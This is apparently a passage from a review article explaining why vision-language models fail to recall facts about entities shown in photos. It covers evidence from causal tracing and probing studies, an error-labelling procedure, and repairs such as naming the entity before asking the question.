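Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, is a simple way to avoid the delay. Once the model has written "Space Needle", the name is part of its text input, and every layer can process it. Venhoff and colleagues prompted the VLMs to describe the image, identify the entity and summarise facts about it before answering.

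Pixtral-12B overtook its backbone, and LLaVA-1.5-13B closed about half of its gap (last two columns of the table). LLaVA-1.5-7B got slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to less structured responses.

These gains fit the two-hop account, but they don't depend on a late first hop. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points, one of the largest improvements in the study, although it started with almost no gap and probes could decode the entity from its early layers. Summarising background knowledge may help for other reasons. Repeating the test with a prompt that asks only for the name would separate the effect of naming the entity from the effect of summarising what the model knows about it.

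### Why the diagnosis needs both kinds of evidence

A researcher who studied only storage would find nothing wrong, because the backbone stores the fact, its early MLPs retrieve it, and the VLM can often answer correctly when the user types the entity's name. She might edit the weights so that the photo produced "Seattle" and wrongly conclude that she had repaired a missing fact.

Evidence about information flow isn't enough to explain the missed fact either. If the tower's identity reaches the question tokens in layer 15, we can't tell whether that is too late unless we know which layers use it to look up the fact. If the lookup happened in layers 18–22, layer 15 would be early enough.

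The same model may also look up a fact differently for the text and image versions of a question. Nikankin and colleagues compared the components that matter for text and image versions of the same task and found that the two versions shared only 18% of them on average. An experimenter who locates a fact in text-only runs therefore still has to test whether the model uses the same location in runs with photos.

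Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) provide such a test in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*. They gave VLMs a passage with a false fact about an entity, followed by the entity's name or photo, and asked about that fact. They used only entities the models recognised and facts the models knew. Removing the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at the image tokens shifted the models from the stored answer towards the one in the passage. The largest shifts came from early MLPs in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL and from layers 9–14 in Ministral 3. The MLPs at the image tokens therefore help to supply stored facts in these models.

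Timing still matters in these models, but for suppressing a stored fact rather than retrieving it. When an entity appears as text, attention to the passage reduces the contribution of the MLPs that would retrieve the stored fact. When the entity appears in a photo, the model can apparently recognise it early enough to retrieve the fact but too late to suppress it. Asked which country a building was in, Gemma 3 12B gave the stored answer instead of the passage's in 2% of cases when the building was named and 83% when it was shown in a photo.

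### Do early layers matter in LLaVA or not?

Basu and colleagues found strong effects in LLaVA's MLP layers 1–4, while Venhoff and colleagues found no early site in the LLaVA models. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Basu and colleagues | Venhoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaVA-7B, multimodal Phi-2 | LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B, LLaVA-MORE-8B |
| What they corrupted | The words "this building"; the photo stayed intact | The image tokens; the question stayed intact |
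| Where they found effects in LLaVA | Early layers, mainly at the replaced words | Middle to late layers at the last position |
| Questions | No stated filter for correct answers | 100 questions the VLM answered correctly |
| Measure | Probability of the model's original answer after restoration | Estimated effect on the whole output distribution |

The corruption probably explains most of the conflict, because restoring early activations at "this building" may recover only the wording of the question. Adding noise to the image removes the tower but leaves the wording intact. If the early MLPs at "building" were retrieving a fact about the tower, restoring them should also help when the image is noised, but the attribution scores suggest that it wouldn't. Storage in layers 1–4 is therefore less likely.

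The choice of questions could contribute as well. Basu and colleagues track whatever the model originally answered, so their averages may include wrong answers. Some wrong answers could be guesses based on the question's wording, which would also make its words look important.

Some of the conflict remains. Even when Basu and colleagues used noise, they found no effects, including in the late layers that mattered in Venhoff and colleagues' study. The amount of noise may explain the difference, but nobody has compared the two set-ups on the same questions. The attribution scores are also estimates, which can be poor when the corruption is large. A direct check would be to restore the early MLPs in LLaVA one window at a time, with noise only on the image.

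### Sorting errors by cause

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, turned this kind of diagnosis into a procedure for labelling individual errors. They used Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with questions about Cohen and colleagues' entities and about species of plants and animals. They removed questions that any of the models could answer with a blank image. The remaining ones go through up to three checks:

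1. Does the model recognise the entity? It has to say yes to the right name and no to three random names of the same type. If it fails, the label is "unknown entity".
2. If it recognises the entity, does it answer the factual question correctly? If so, the label is "success".
3. If not, does it answer correctly when the question includes the name? If so, the label is "unrecallable fact", and otherwise "unknown fact".

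A fifth label, "visual-evidence failure", is for images that the researchers blurred or otherwise degraded until the model stopped recognising the entity.

For Cohen and colleagues' entities, 37–38% of the questions involved unknown facts, 14–21% involved unrecallable facts and 9–23% involved unknown entities, depending on the model. For species, 51–64% of the questions involved unknown facts. The failure that Venhoff and colleagues describe therefore occurs in these data, but it is not the most common one.

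The researchers then tested whether probes could predict the label before the model began its answer. They measured performance with PR-AUC, which summarises how well a probe finds the cases of interest without raising false alarms. Unlike AUROC, its score for random guessing depends on how common those cases are. The averages over the four models are:

| Decision | Best activations to read | Probe | Random |
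|---|---|---|---|
| Is the entity recognised? | Last image token | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Is the image degraded or the entity unknown? | Last image token | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Will the answer be right, if the entity is recognised? | Last eight prompt tokens | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Is the fact unrecallable or unknown? | Last eight prompt tokens | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probe may have scored 97.0 only by detecting blur or noise, since all the images in one group are artificially degraded and none in the other are. In the last row, which matters most for the two-hop problem, the probe is barely better than chance. Even that comparison is uncertain, because unknown facts far outnumbered unrecallable ones. Unless the researchers balanced the two groups, random guessing should score nearer 30 or 70 than 50. For now, asking the question again with the entity's name is a much better test than reading the activations.

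The labels also depend on what counts as recognition. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied four newer models that reason at length before answering, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B. On the ViQuAE benchmark, 76.3% of the models' errors came from mistaking the entity for another one, and naming the entity fixed 84.9% of those. In Vo and colleagues' data, unknown entities account for at most a third of the errors.

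The tests differ, as do the benchmarks and models. Min and colleagues had a language model check which entity appeared in the written reasoning. Vo and colleagues used a yes/no test, which a model that recognises only "some Chinese palace" may pass by accepting the right name and rejecting three random ones. If telling the model the palace's name then corrects its answer, the error counts as an unrecallable fact, although the model never identified the building. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their test while representing the entity too coarsely to answer the question. Asking the model to supply the name is a stricter check, though it requires a list of acceptable variants.

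### Matching the repair to the cause

If the model gives the wrong city even when the question contains the name, a developer can supply the fact by putting a relevant passage in the prompt or editing the weights. After an edit, she should check the answer both when the question gives the name and when it uses the photo.

If the model can't name the building, adding facts about the Space Needle won't help. A clearer photo may, and so may training that directs the model to distinctive details. Min and colleagues inserted short texts into models' reasoning when the models were about to name the wrong entity. Mentioning a distinctive detail, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while a general description of the image raised it by 2.1. They then used reinforcement learning to reward models for mentioning such details. This raised recognition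 accuracy by only about two points on average, and accuracy on factual questions by a similar amount, without any training on those facts.

If the model knows the fact and can name the building, the simplest way to make the name available earlier is to ask for it first and then put it in the question. Vo and colleagues did this for errors that their probes labelled as unrecallable, using GPT-5 to rewrite the question with the name the VLM had given. For the other labels, GPT-5 repaired the image, identified the entity or supplied facts. Together, these repairs raised accuracy by 31–39 points. Most of the gain usually came from supplied facts, but evidence from a stronger model would probably help many questions whatever their label. Giving every question the same help would show how much the diagnosis adds.

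More training on images may remove the delay itself. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL's gap is small because it was trained on over 4 trillion tokens of multimodal data, but they did not test this by varying the amount of training in one model. Naming the entity first takes far less compute and also shows the user which building the model has identified. But it doesn't solve every timing problem. Paraselli and colleagues found that when a passage contradicted a stored fact, written reasoning did little to reduce the difference between names and photos.
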